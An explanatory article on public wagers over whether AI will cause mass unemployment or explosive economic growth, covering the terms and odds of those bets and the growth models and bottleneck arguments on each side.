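# Bets on job collapse and rapid growth as tests of transformative AI

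## What a bet on transformative AI has to specify

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some researchers and company executives expect it within years, followed by mass unemployment, extremely fast economic growth or both. Sceptics think AI will be more like electricity or the internet, with effects that unfold over decades. Since 2023, people on both sides have made public bets with each other, for stakes ranging from a few hundred dollars to tens of thousands. The written terms are usually more interesting than the money, because the two sides have to agree in advance on what would count as the predicted change.

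These terms often use the same few economic statistics. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year, and gross world product (GWP) is the same total for the whole world. Economists call either figure "real" when they have corrected it for inflation, so that a rise means more output and not just higher prices. Real GDP per head is real GDP divided by the population, so a country cannot raise it just by adding people.

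The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that has no job, and the labour force includes only people who have a job or are looking for one. Someone who gives up looking is no longer counted in the labour force, so the rate can fall even in a weak job market. The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026) reports that US employers shed a net 6,000 jobs in November 2026, while unemployment fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent. The jobs figure comes from a survey of employers and the unemployment rate from a survey of households. The rate had been 4.5 percent a year earlier, and the article attributes the decline since then to a smaller workforce.

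A forecast that AI will "upend the job market" fits almost any outcome. To make it falsifiable, meaning that evidence could show it to be wrong, the forecaster has to name a quantity, a threshold, a date and a source of data. These make up the resolution criterion, the written condition that decides who wins a bet. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Bryan Caplan, an economist who often bets in public, first describes in general terms his disagreement with Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He then dismisses this description as "vague poetry" and replaces it with thresholds for real gross world product (GWP) and a deadline at the end of 2044. As the data source, the two men chose Caplan's own judgement over the official figures.

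Other bets rely on published numbers. Econlib's *I Lose a Bet with Bryan Caplan* recounts a 2011 wager tied to one numbered table from the National Center for Education Statistics. Caplan won without noticing because he thought the end date was a year later.

### Unemployment in 2027: Grilo against Manheim

One short bet has all four parts. Vasco Grilo, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum and mostly regards AI as a normal technology, made it on 19 May 2025 with David Manheim, a "superforecaster" (a title the forecasting company Good Judgment gives to people with an unusually accurate record). *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate in…* (Grilo, 2025) sets out the terms. The quantity is the average of the monthly US unemployment rates for 2027, and the source is FRED, the public database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. If the average is above 8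 percent, Grilo donates $2,000 to an organisation of Manheim's choice in January 2028. Otherwise, Manheim donates $1,000 to one of Grilo's choice.

The stakes imply a break-even probability, the probability of the event at which the bet has zero expected gain. Call the probability of unemployment above 8 percent *p*. Manheim gains $2,000 with probability *p* and loses $1,000 with probability 1 − *p*, so his expected gain in dollars is

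2,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) = 3,000*p* − 1,000.

This is zero when *p* is 1/3. In general, someone who stakes *S* to win *W* breaks even when their chance of winning is *S*/(*S* + *W*). Grilo stakes $2,000 to win $1,000, so to at least break even he needs a 2/3 or higher chance that unemployment stays at or below 8 percent, which means *p* must be at most 1/3. These two probabilities are easy to confuse, and Grilo's post at first gave 1/3 as his break-even chance of winning, until a reader corrected him.

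The calculation leaves out the risk that someone does not pay. It also treats a dollar as worth the same in both outcomes, but Manheim pointed out that this is not true for him. Money will be worth more to him if he is right about the economy, so the bet is also a hedge.

If both men expect to gain from the bet, Manheim's probability is at least 1/3 and Grilo's is at most 1/3. The odds don't narrow the range further, since someone who put the chance at 35 percent would take Manheim's side, as would someone who put it at 95 percent. Onlookers tend to infer more than this from odds. Karnofsky stands to win $5,000 from Caplan or lose $1,000, and a reader of Caplan asked whether Karnofsky must therefore see a chance above 1/6 but below 1/2. The stakes imply only the lower bound, since a person who believed in a 60 percent chance would accept those terms even more gladly. Another reader made a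 similar point in a comment on Caplan (2016), *Tyler on the meta-lesson of our unemployment bet*, about a wager with the economist Tyler Cowen that was unrelated to AI. Cowen had committed himself only to a chance above 9 percent, and someone who expects to lose nine times in ten has little reason to be embarrassed by losing.

Manheim explained himself in the comments, which are better evidence than the odds. He thought the bet was close to fair, claimed no large edge, and mainly wanted to put his unusually pessimistic view on the record.

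The AI researcher Thomas Kwa objected to this and would have taken Grilo's side. For unemployment to pass 8 percent, he argued, AI would have to destroy jobs faster than people could find new ones, during an upswing that AI had created and while robots were still far from ready for most physical work. He thought that 2029 might be different. Grilo then offered him the same 2-to-1 odds on 2029, with Grilo's $10,000 against Kwa's $5,000. Kwa declined, but he argued that if Grilo would give 2 to 1 on a year that leaves AI much more time, the 2027 bet should have been at 3 to 1 or better for Manheim, which would put the break-even probability at 1/4 or lower.

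Kwa was concerned about what other people learn from the bet. Suppose Manheim's probability was 35 percent and Grilo's was 5 percent. Any break-even probability between those figures would suit them both, and the midpoint, 20 percent, corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. Odds of 2 to 1 correspond to about 33 percent, which is near the top of the range and makes the two men look closer to agreement than they are. Another commenter, Dan Keys, thought this was a common problem because people who see betting as a virtue accept terms that are roughly neutral for them just to get a bet made, so the public learns less. The objection seems right. Manheim answered that he would obviously have been happy with better odds.

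US unemployment has stayed low so far, which favours Grilo. The rate was between 4.1 and 4.3 percent from March to October 2026, according to The Tribune's *US nonfarm payrolls rise by 165,000 in October* (2026). It fell to 4.0 percent in November. If the rate started 2027 at 4 percent and climbed steadily, it would have to pass 12 percent by December for the year to average more than 8 percent. A rate of 8 percent would mean nearly 14 million unemployed Americans, compared with 7.1 million in October.

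If Manheim won, that would not show that AI caused the unemployment. He took his side partly because he has shorter timelines for AI, and partly because he is pessimistic about US economic policy and the risk of a recession. In his rough model, either the AI companies keep doing well, which suggests that their products are displacing workers, or they do badly and the stock market crashes. Unemployment could rise in both cases. A recession that pushed the rate above 8 percent would be a false alarm, meaning that the rate crossed the threshold for reasons other than AI. The opposite error is a missed signal, where a transformation happens but the rate does not cross the threshold before the bet ends. This could happen because workers who lose their jobs to AI and stop looking for new ones do not count as unemployed.

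A bet also has to specify its data source. A reader asked Grilo what would happen if there were no reliable figures by 2027. Grilo replied that the bet resolves on whatever FRED reports, reliable or not, and that he and Manheim had not discussed what to do if FRED reported nothing. Manheim suggested that they could appoint an arbiter or call the bet off.

The terms do not specify whether an average of eleven months would count if the unemployment rate for one month of 2027 were missing. A US federal government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 caused such a gap. It delayed the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025) for September, which put unemployment at 4.4 percent, by more than six weeks, and the October household survey never took place. Our Today's *U.S. unemployment rate was relatively stable at 4.4% in September 2025* (2025) reported that the bureau would not fill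 the gap later. A year later, IndustryWeek's *October Jobs Report* (2026) still had no October 2025 rate to compare with the new one.

### Bets on what AI can do

Grilo and Manheim bet on the state of the economy, while other bettors have chosen the abilities of AI systems. The best-known case is the wager of 30 December 2024 between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of that year. Some are things that ordinary adults do, such as following the plot of a new film or novel or learning an unfamiliar video game. Others require professional skill: writing legal briefs without invented cases, writing accurate obituaries, producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and translating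 mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The remaining three are producing Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. Brundage needs at least one of these three to reach eight.

The bet gives Marcus 10-to-1 odds. He donates $2,000 if he loses, and Brundage donates $20,000 if Marcus wins. To break even, Brundage needs a 10/11 chance of winning, or about 91 percent, while Marcus needs only about a 9 percent chance that AI falls short. Marcus is plainly more confident than that, and the two men added a note asking readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. They also promised to donate these sums whoever wins, so the result decides who picks the charity but not what either man pays.

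In Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Brundage a 17 percent chance early in 2025. They thought AI would very likely do several of the individual tasks before 2030 (99 percent for answering questions about a novel, 90 percent for the proofs), so their doubts were about the deadline and the hardest tasks. The bet is still open. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, Taylor judged at the end of 2025 that AI could perhaps pass the reading task but could not yet do any four of the ten. That judgment is almost a year old, and AI has improved quickly since.

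Marcus and Brundage let a panel of judges decide what is "Pulitzer-calibre", with broad discretion and possibly months to do it. They have already had to clarify the obituary task, and to soften the proofs task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. Even much simpler criteria can lead to disputes. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes a bet on whether an image generator could draw at least three of five odd scenes correctly. In September 2022 the blog's author, Scott Alexander, counted three successes and declared victory. The evaluators counted one, partly because a llama had no clear bell on its tail and a basketball was more orange than red.

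Caplan based a bet on his own exams, which already had a marking scheme. His opponent was Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. ChatGPT had scored 31 out of 100, a D, on Caplan's midterm in labour economics. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan argues that new technologies fall short of their promises at least 95 percent of the time and that enthusiasm for AI looks like mass hysteria. Barnett picks an AI by 30 January 2029, and Caplan gives it his six most recent midterms, with one attempt at each. Barnett wins $500 if the AI earns an A or A- on at least five. Otherwise Caplan wins $500. Caplan grades the exams, and Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok.

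The test came much sooner than Caplan had expected. OpenAI released GPT-4 within three months, and Caplan reports in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam. He had imagined a C that year and a B three years later. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett had marked a separate attempt more harshly, at 66, which was still an A. To rule out luck or leaked answers, Caplan then tried an exam for a course he had never taught, and he reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that the model's 74 out of 90 was the highest score in the class. He still did not concede. He gave himself a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck, and noted that inflation was eroding what he would have to repay, since Barnett had handed over his $500 at the start. By July 2023, in *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan was calling Barnett likely to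 win the midterm bet, which formally runs until January 2029.

Barnett has also misjudged the pace of AI. He and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu once offered to bet at even odds that at most one of several milestones, such as a score above 80 percent on every subject of a broad knowledge test, would be reached by the start of 2026. Traders in the Manifold prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* later gave them an 8 percent chance of winning.

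### Why many bettors prefer economic measures

An AI that does well on exams may change very little else. Readers made this point when Caplan announced the bet, and one wrote that passing midterms has no economic value except to students who want to cheat. OpenAI's GDPval resembles paid work far more closely, since it was built with the help of hundreds of experts from realistic tasks in a wide range of US jobs. Yet Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 reached parity with those experts soon after the test came out, while the effects of AI on the economy remained muted.

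The term AGI (artificial general intelligence) does not make a bet specific either. Taylor finds it less useful every year, and the forecasts in that review show why. One forecaster defines AGI as an algorithm that proves theorems as well as he does, another as AI that can do all jobs, and a third looks for a system that can invent its own scientific hypotheses. Two people could take opposite sides of a bet on "AGI by 2028" and both claim to have won.

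Economic statistics avoid much of this. Government statisticians compile them for other purposes, by published methods, and an AI company cannot train a model to score well on the national accounts. They also measure the outcomes in dispute, which are whether people keep their jobs and how fast output grows. This is why the essayist Freddie deBoer built his wager, reproduced on Manifold, from economic conditions such as the level of inequality. It is also why *Growth bet* (2026), the terms of a wager on US real GDP per head, includes even the code number of the price index for adjusting the payments.

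The drawback of economic measures is that they reflect AI's effects late and mix them with everything else that moves an economy. Marcus and Brundage count a task as done if AI could do it at modest cost, even if nobody has built the system. Such a system doesn't show up in GDP until people build it, buy it and reorganise their work around it. Barnett expects that delay to matter. In a forecast collected by Taylor, he expects AI 2027, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress, to look roughly correct "based on vibes" until around 2029, but he does not expect US GDP to grow by more than 15 percent in any year up to then. If he is right, people who bet on fast AI could win on capabilities but lose on the economy in the same year.

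## The case that AI will break the historical pattern of growth and work

Income per head in the world's leading economies has grown at a fairly steady pace for about 150 years, while electricity, the car and the internet spread. Some people who build AI expect it to end that pattern within a decade or so, with growth several times faster than today's and far fewer office jobs. Three of those making the most specific claims, Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Sholto Douglas, work for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They know the technology well, but their employer benefits from high expectations.

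### Claims about jobs and growth

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his best-known forecast in May 2025. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) paraphrases him as warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. It also quotes him imagining a future in which cancer is cured, "the economy grows at 10% a year" and "20% of people don't have jobs". The first year has passed with US unemployment close to 4 percent, and the five-year period ends in May 2030.

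Amodei used a weaker verb in his own written forecast. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), predicts that AI "will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1–5 years". A disrupted job may still exist, with different duties. The new forecast runs until January 2031. Lichtenberg's *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Amodei was changing his message on jobs.

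Others sometimes repeat Amodei's prediction without the words "entry-level", which makes it a much bigger claim. Fortune (2025) recalled it as a prediction that AI would wipe out half of all white-collar jobs. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts 62.4 percent of US workers in "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office work. Half of those jobs would be about 31 percent of all employment, well above the highest unemployment rate Amodei mentioned. The claim about entry-level jobs is harder to check because the official US classification sorts jobs by type of work, not by seniority.

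Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, paraphrase Amodei as saying that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. According to the newsletter post *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, his January essay treats sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent as plausible. Neither range comes with a date by which growth would reach it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. As Moll and Imas quote him, the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, recommends "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s". Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100 percent a year, but Douglas doesn't specify how many doublings he expects, and a bet with him would have to settle that first. Two doublings in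 ten years would require growth of about 15 percent a year, three would require 23 percent, and ten would require 100 percent.

According to *FP! Week In Review #41*, a critical newsletter, a scenario called AI 2040 has real GDP growing by 50 percent in 2032 and then by an average of 100 percent a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12 percent.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a figure in dollars in a lecture in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. He said that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) quotes his admission that this "sounds very outlandish" and his condition, "the technology continuing to get better". The figure is real, not nominal. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* gives it more exactly as $44.4 trillion in 2025 prices. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic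 Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* puts current GDP at $30.77 trillion. Over four years, the yearly growth rate is

(44.4 / 30.77)¹ᐟ⁴ − 1 ≈ 0.096,

or 9.6 percent.

Clark took the $44 trillion figure from the most extreme of three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, who attach no probabilities to them, so it shouldn't be read as his forecast. His own expectations have been lower. In 2025, he predicted growth of 3 to 5 percent on Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*. In September 2026, he said in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the…* that the technology would keep advancing very fast but that spreading it through the economy would probably be harder.

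### Why AI workers would speed up growth

The 30 percent threshold comes from Davidson (2021), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson asked how likely explosive growth was by 2100, and defined it as growth of gross world product above 30 percent a year, about ten times the historical rate. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* notes that Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu use the same definition in their later review, and that the world economy would double every two to three years at that pace.

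Davidson looks at the last 10,000 years, not just the past 150. Over that longer period, growth of the world economy has sped up a great deal. For most of that time, more output meant more food and so more people, who then produced more and had more ideas. This loop broke in the late 19th century with the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as countries grew richer. Extra output still paid for more machines and more research, but it no longer led to more workers.

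AI could again let economic growth expand the workforce, which would in turn produce more growth. An economy can build computers and run AI systems on them, but it cannot spend money today to have more adult workers next year. Matthew Barnett, who took Caplan's exam bet, bases much of his case for explosive growth on the argument that once an AI system can do a job, a company can run as many copies of it as its computers can support. Clark made the same argument in Bangkok when he asked what it would mean to run "hundreds or thousands of copies of me".

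A production function, a formula for how much an economy can make from its inputs, shows why this matters. A standard version with AI workers added is

*Y* = *A* *K*ᵅ (*H* + *N*)¹⁻ᵅ.

*Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *H* is the number of human workers, and *N* is the number of AI workers, counted by how many humans they could replace. *A* is productivity, which rises with new ideas. The exponent α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, typically 0.4.

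In an economy without AI workers, doubling capital raises output by only 32 percent, because the same number of people have twice as many machines. The next doubling costs twice as much and again adds 32 percent. Investment alone therefore can't sustain growth, which in the long run depends on new ideas and population.

Now suppose that AI workers can do every job and greatly outnumber humans, so that *H* hardly matters. Doubling both *K* and *N* now doubles output, and the economy can buy both. Let *c* be the cost of one AI worker and *W* = *K* + *cN* the total value of the machines and AI workers. Output is highest when a share α of *W* goes to machines and the rest to AI workers. With that split, the formula becomes

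*Y* = *BW*, where *B* = *A* αᵅ ((1 − α)/*c*)¹⁻ᵅ.

If the economy invests a share *s* of its output each year and a share *δ* of *W* wears out, *W* grows at the rate

*g* = *sB* − *δ*.

This rate does not fall as the economy grows. Capital and AI workers are fixed shares of *W*, and output is proportional to *W*, so all three grow at the rate *g*.

Suppose an economy invests 30 percent of its output, loses 10 percent of its machines and AI workers to wear each year, and has a *B* of 0.8. If *W* is 100, output is 80. Investment adds 24 and wear removes 10, so *W* is 114 the next year and output is 91.2. The economy grows by 14 percent a year for as long as these numbers hold.

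The ability to copy AI workers leads to fast growth only if the copies are cheap enough. If the economy starts with capital worth 3.5 years of output, a *B* of 0.8 means an AI worker costs about a fifth of what an average human worker produces in a year. If it cost a full year of that output, *B* would be about 0.31. Investment would then add only 9.3 to a stock of 100 while 10 wore out, so the AI workforce would shrink.

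Research makes fast growth accelerate. *B* is proportional to productivity, *A*, so every new idea that raises *A* also raises *g*. But ideas get harder to find. Korinek and colleagues use an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and other economists, which implies that research effort has to grow about 3.1 times as fast as productivity to keep productivity growth steady. The number of human researchers can't grow very fast for long. But if the number of AI researchers grows 14 percent a year, like the rest of the AI workforce, productivity can grow by about 14/3.1, or 4.5 percent, a year.

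With that productivity growth, output in the example grows by 19 percent in the first year and 24 percent in the fifth, and the growth rate passes 30 percent in the tenth. These figures still understate the effect, because the AI workforce now grows faster each year and supplies more researchers.

Even Moll and Imas, who consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, accept the mathematics of a growth explosion. They derive one from a slightly extended textbook model and write that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits. They object to the assumptions, above all that AI will soon do nearly everything people pay for and leave no bottlenecks.

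### Epoch's model

Epoch AI built a larger model, called GATE, to see how much automation rapid growth requires. Its AI workforce grows through more chips, better chips and better algorithms. Tasks in the model depend on each other, so the ones AI cannot do hold back the rest. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth can still exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires automating about 50 to 70 percent of them.

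Potlogea and Ho then changed three assumptions to try to slow growth in the model. They assumed that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, that investors do not know how much work AI will be able to automate, and that people whose tasks disappear cannot move to other tasks. When AI had automated 40 percent of tasks, the world economy in the model still grew 12 percent a year with all three changes, about the peak rate of the fast-growing East Asian economies of the 20th century. Growth still became explosive around full automation.

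The model does much worse on dates. Its default settings give growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 50 times the total commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data centre project. The first two slowing assumptions reduce the initial investment from 24 to 15 percent of gross world product, which is still far above actual investment. Potlogea and Ho have several possible explanations for the gap but don't know which is right.

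This gap weakens the forecast considerably, because investment creates the AI workers. GATE is more useful as an argument that partial automation could be enough for very fast growth. Potlogea and Ho are similarly moderate. They think it is a mistake to put the chance of explosive growth this century below 1 percent or above 99 percent.

### Anthropic's extreme scenario

Korinek and colleagues built their model for Anthropic to work out what different assumptions about AI would mean for the US economy by 2030. They start by estimating that in mid-2026 AI could affect about 14 percent of the economy's tasks, weighted by pay, and that people used it for about 10 percent of the instances of those tasks. By this estimate, AI had a part in about 1.4 percent of all work.

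In the extreme scenario, these figures rise to 50 and 60 percent by the start of 2030, so AI has a part in 30 percent of all work, or about half of cognitive work. It does 90 percent of this without a human worker, more than doubles productivity on each task, and creates no new tasks for people to do. The direct gain in productivity is roughly

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.144.

The first number is labour's share of income, the next two are the shares of tasks and instances, and the last is the gain per task in logarithms. The exact solution is 13.4 percent. GDP ends up 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, mostly because investors respond by expanding the stock of machines and computers by 56 percent.

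In the scenario, unemployment rises because laid-off office workers struggle to find other work. Employers lay them off because cognitive wages fall too slowly to save their jobs. The scenario assumes that looking for a job outside cognitive work is only 4 percent as effective as looking within it, compared with 17 percent in normal times. Workers outside cognitive work, such as electricians and construction workers, become relatively scarce, so their wages are 34 percent higher than they would be without AI, while cognitive wages are 11.5 percent lower.

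| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the previous 12 months | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

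In the extreme scenario, overall unemployment is just inside Amodei's range of 10 to 20 percent. But cognitive employment falls by about a fifth, far less than the loss of half of all white-collar jobs that Fortune described.

The growth figure is a change in logarithms, equal to 16.6 percent in ordinary terms, and it covers only the twelve months before January 2030. Over the whole period from mid-2026, growth averages about 10 percent a year. Official annual figures compare average output in one calendar year with average output in the year before. Because growth in the scenario is still speeding up during 2029, the official figure for that year would be lower, probably under 15 percent. Someone who bet on 15 percent growth in a calendar year by 2029 could therefore lose even if the extreme scenario came true.

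The scenario also depends much less on research than Davidson's argument does. By 2030, AI has raised the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent, because physical tasks still slow research and new ideas take years to accumulate. Nearly all the growth comes from AI taking over more work and becoming more productive at it, and from the investment that follows. Growth could slow again once AI had taken over most cognitive work, so one year above 15 percent would not show that growth had permanently accelerated. The paper leaves out some ways AI could speed up its own development, and Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound.

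The three scenarios are illustrations, and the inputs for 2030 are assumptions. To compare the scenarios with public opinion, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI's future abilities and use. When they put the median answers into the model, the results were close to the substantial scenario. This result reflects what people expect, so it is not much evidence about which scenario is right.

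### What each claim predicts, and by when

| Source | Observable result | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone; unemployment of 10 to 20 percent | May 2030 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs disrupted | January 2031 |
| Amodei on growth | 10 to 15 or 10 to 20 percent a year | None |
| Aschenbrenner | Growth of 30 percent a year or more | Mid-2030s |
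| Douglas | Repeated doublings of the economy | End of 2039 |
| *FP! Week In Review #41* on AI 2040 | Growth of 50 percent, then 100 percent on average; employment at 12 percent | 2032 for the first figure, 2037 for the second |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Growth of 15.4 percent; unemployment of 11.9 percent | January 2030 |
| Potlogea and Ho | Growth of 12 to more than 20 percent once AI automates 30 to 40 percent of tasks | None |
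| Davidson | World growth above 30 percent, as a possibility | 2100 |

Most of these claims are about what could happen, so little economic change by the end date would make them look less likely but wouldn't refute them. The claims about jobs have the earliest dates. Someone who accepts Davidson's argument could still reasonably expect explosive growth later in the century even if every bet on the 2020s failed.

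Signs may appear before the thresholds are close. In slides for the Bank of England, Korinek lists money, chips, talent and energy flowing into the AI sector as early symptoms of a take-off, along with rapid advances in what AI can do. These are weak evidence on their own, since an investment bubble would also draw in money and chips. Wages may be more informative. In the extreme scenario, pay rises quickly for manual and personal-service workers while it falls behind for office workers, and an ordinary recession probably would not produce that pattern.

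Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing. The effects on the whole economy come later. AI has had only muted effects on the US labour market so far, which Korinek and colleagues consider consistent with both the modest scenario and the very beginning of a more extreme one. In their model, almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Manheim could therefore lose his bet on unemployment in 2027 even if the economy were already on the more extreme path.

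## The case that the economy will stay within its historical range

The most serious sceptics about growth accept that AI is becoming much more capable. The economists Alex Imas and Ben Moll think an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun, but they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Imas is Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind and a professor at the University of Chicago. He and Moll suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, though they call the uncertainty around these figures enormous and make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Moll has staked $40,000 on a similar view in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Other sceptics, such as deBoer, also doubt the technology.

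Even their baseline of 4 to 5 percent growth would be at least twice the historical rate. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which summarizes work by the Stanford economist Charles Jones.

Moll and Imas think people accept high growth rates too easily because they don't work out how rich those rates would make a country. They recommend first asking how much richer the country will be in 15 years, then calculating the growth rate that requires. Doubling income in that time takes average growth of 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make the country ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, it has to average about 6.1 percent over the next ten for income to double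 by year 15. This exercise is useful for checking intuitions about growth, but it doesn't predict the effects of AI.

### What double-digit growth would require

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold at once. One is that automation spreads quickly through the whole economy, which took earlier technologies decades. Conversable Economist repeats Jones's observation that an ordinary desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the economy has kept growing at about its old pace. Growth may have needed electricity, antibiotics, aeroplanes and the internet just to stay at 2 percent.

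Rapid growth also requires people to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates, and farming shows why they might not. In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, his review of Davidson's report, Benjamin Jones describes an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester. Productivity gains like this made food cheap, and agriculture shrank from about half of US GDP to a couple of percent. Spending moved to things that are still hard to produce, such as medical care and restaurant meals. Because of this effect, which economists call Baumol's cost disease, progress in a sector matters less to overall growth as that sector gets cheaper.

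Moll and Imas expect several kinds of work to resist automation, including messy jobs and "relational" work. In *Take the messy job*, Owens (2026) reports on a new book by three economists, who argue that the messiest jobs are more likely to survive AI than the hardest ones. In Patel's podcast interview *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas defines relational goods and services as those whose value depends partly on human involvement. Ballet is an example, since many people would not pay to watch a robot dance. Patel asks whether people serving other people could ever be a large part of an economy where machines do everything else. AI also can't create more land or natural resources.

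Forecasts of rapid growth also assume that someone will buy the output. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, from the newsletter Ghosts of Electricity, imagines an economy that produces only fish and coconuts. When machines take over fishing, workers move to the coconut groves, fish gets cheaper and output rises. Then someone invents a coconut harvester. The workers now earn nothing, so they can't buy anything. The owners want only 10 fish and 10 coconuts each, or 200 units in total, and their machines can already produce 10,000, so they have no reason to build more.

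This result depends on the owners never wanting more than a fixed amount. If they wanted larger houses or more data centres, the machines would keep running. A government could also tax the owners and give the money to the workers. Weak demand could delay a boom, but it seems a less convincing obstacle than work that AI can't do.

AI-driven cyberattacks could also slow growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that an economy with many essential parts is easy to damage, and gives the example that someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system. Such an attack could cause a bad year, but it would have to be very destructive or happen repeatedly to hold growth down for a decade.

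Finally, Moll and Imas think double-digit growth requires AI to automate research. Benjamin Jones doubts that it can do so quickly, because theories need experiments. An AI that needed a bigger particle collider to test its ideas, for example, would have to wait years for the result. But double-digit growth doesn't seem to require automated research, since the simple model from the previous section produced growth of 14 percent a year without any new ideas. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek (2023) similarly conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research without it might not be enough. The sceptics' case therefore depends mostly on the claim that AI will not automate all of production soon.

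### The bottleneck argument in numbers

If AI became extremely good at some tasks while others stayed as they are, the gain to the economy would depend on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily people replace one thing with another when relative prices change. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 percent fall in the relative price of a task leads people to use only about 5 percent more of it compared with other tasks, so they spend a smaller share of their money on it.

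Suppose the tasks that AI can do make up a share *s* of the economy today. Let *x* be the output of those tasks, *z* the output of all other tasks and *y* total output, each as a multiple of its present level. With an elasticity of 0.5,

1/*y* = *s*/*x* + (1 − *s*)/*z*.

If *s* is 0.3 and the other tasks don't change, doubling the output of the AI tasks raises total output by 18 percent. A tenfold increase raises it by 37 percent. If AI became infinitely productive, the term *s*/*x* would disappear, leaving

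*y* = 1/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.43.

Unlimited productivity in 30 percent of the economy would raise output by at most 43 percent. Spread over a decade, that is about 3.6 percent a year. Ordinary growth of 2 percent would bring the total to about 5.7 percent, and growth would fall back once AI had delivered the whole gain. Similarly, if a ten-hour job includes three hours at a computer, even a perfect computer can only cut the job to seven hours.

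Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a more general formula. For any elasticity σ below 1, the ceiling is

*y* = (1/(1 − *s*))ᵏ, where *k* = σ/(1 − σ).

They use an elasticity of 0.3, which makes the bottlenecks tighter. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would add less than 1 percent to output. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work at about a third of GDP. Infinite productivity there would add about 19 percent, or 1.8 percent a year over a decade. (Their preliminary draft rounds the total to 18 percent.)

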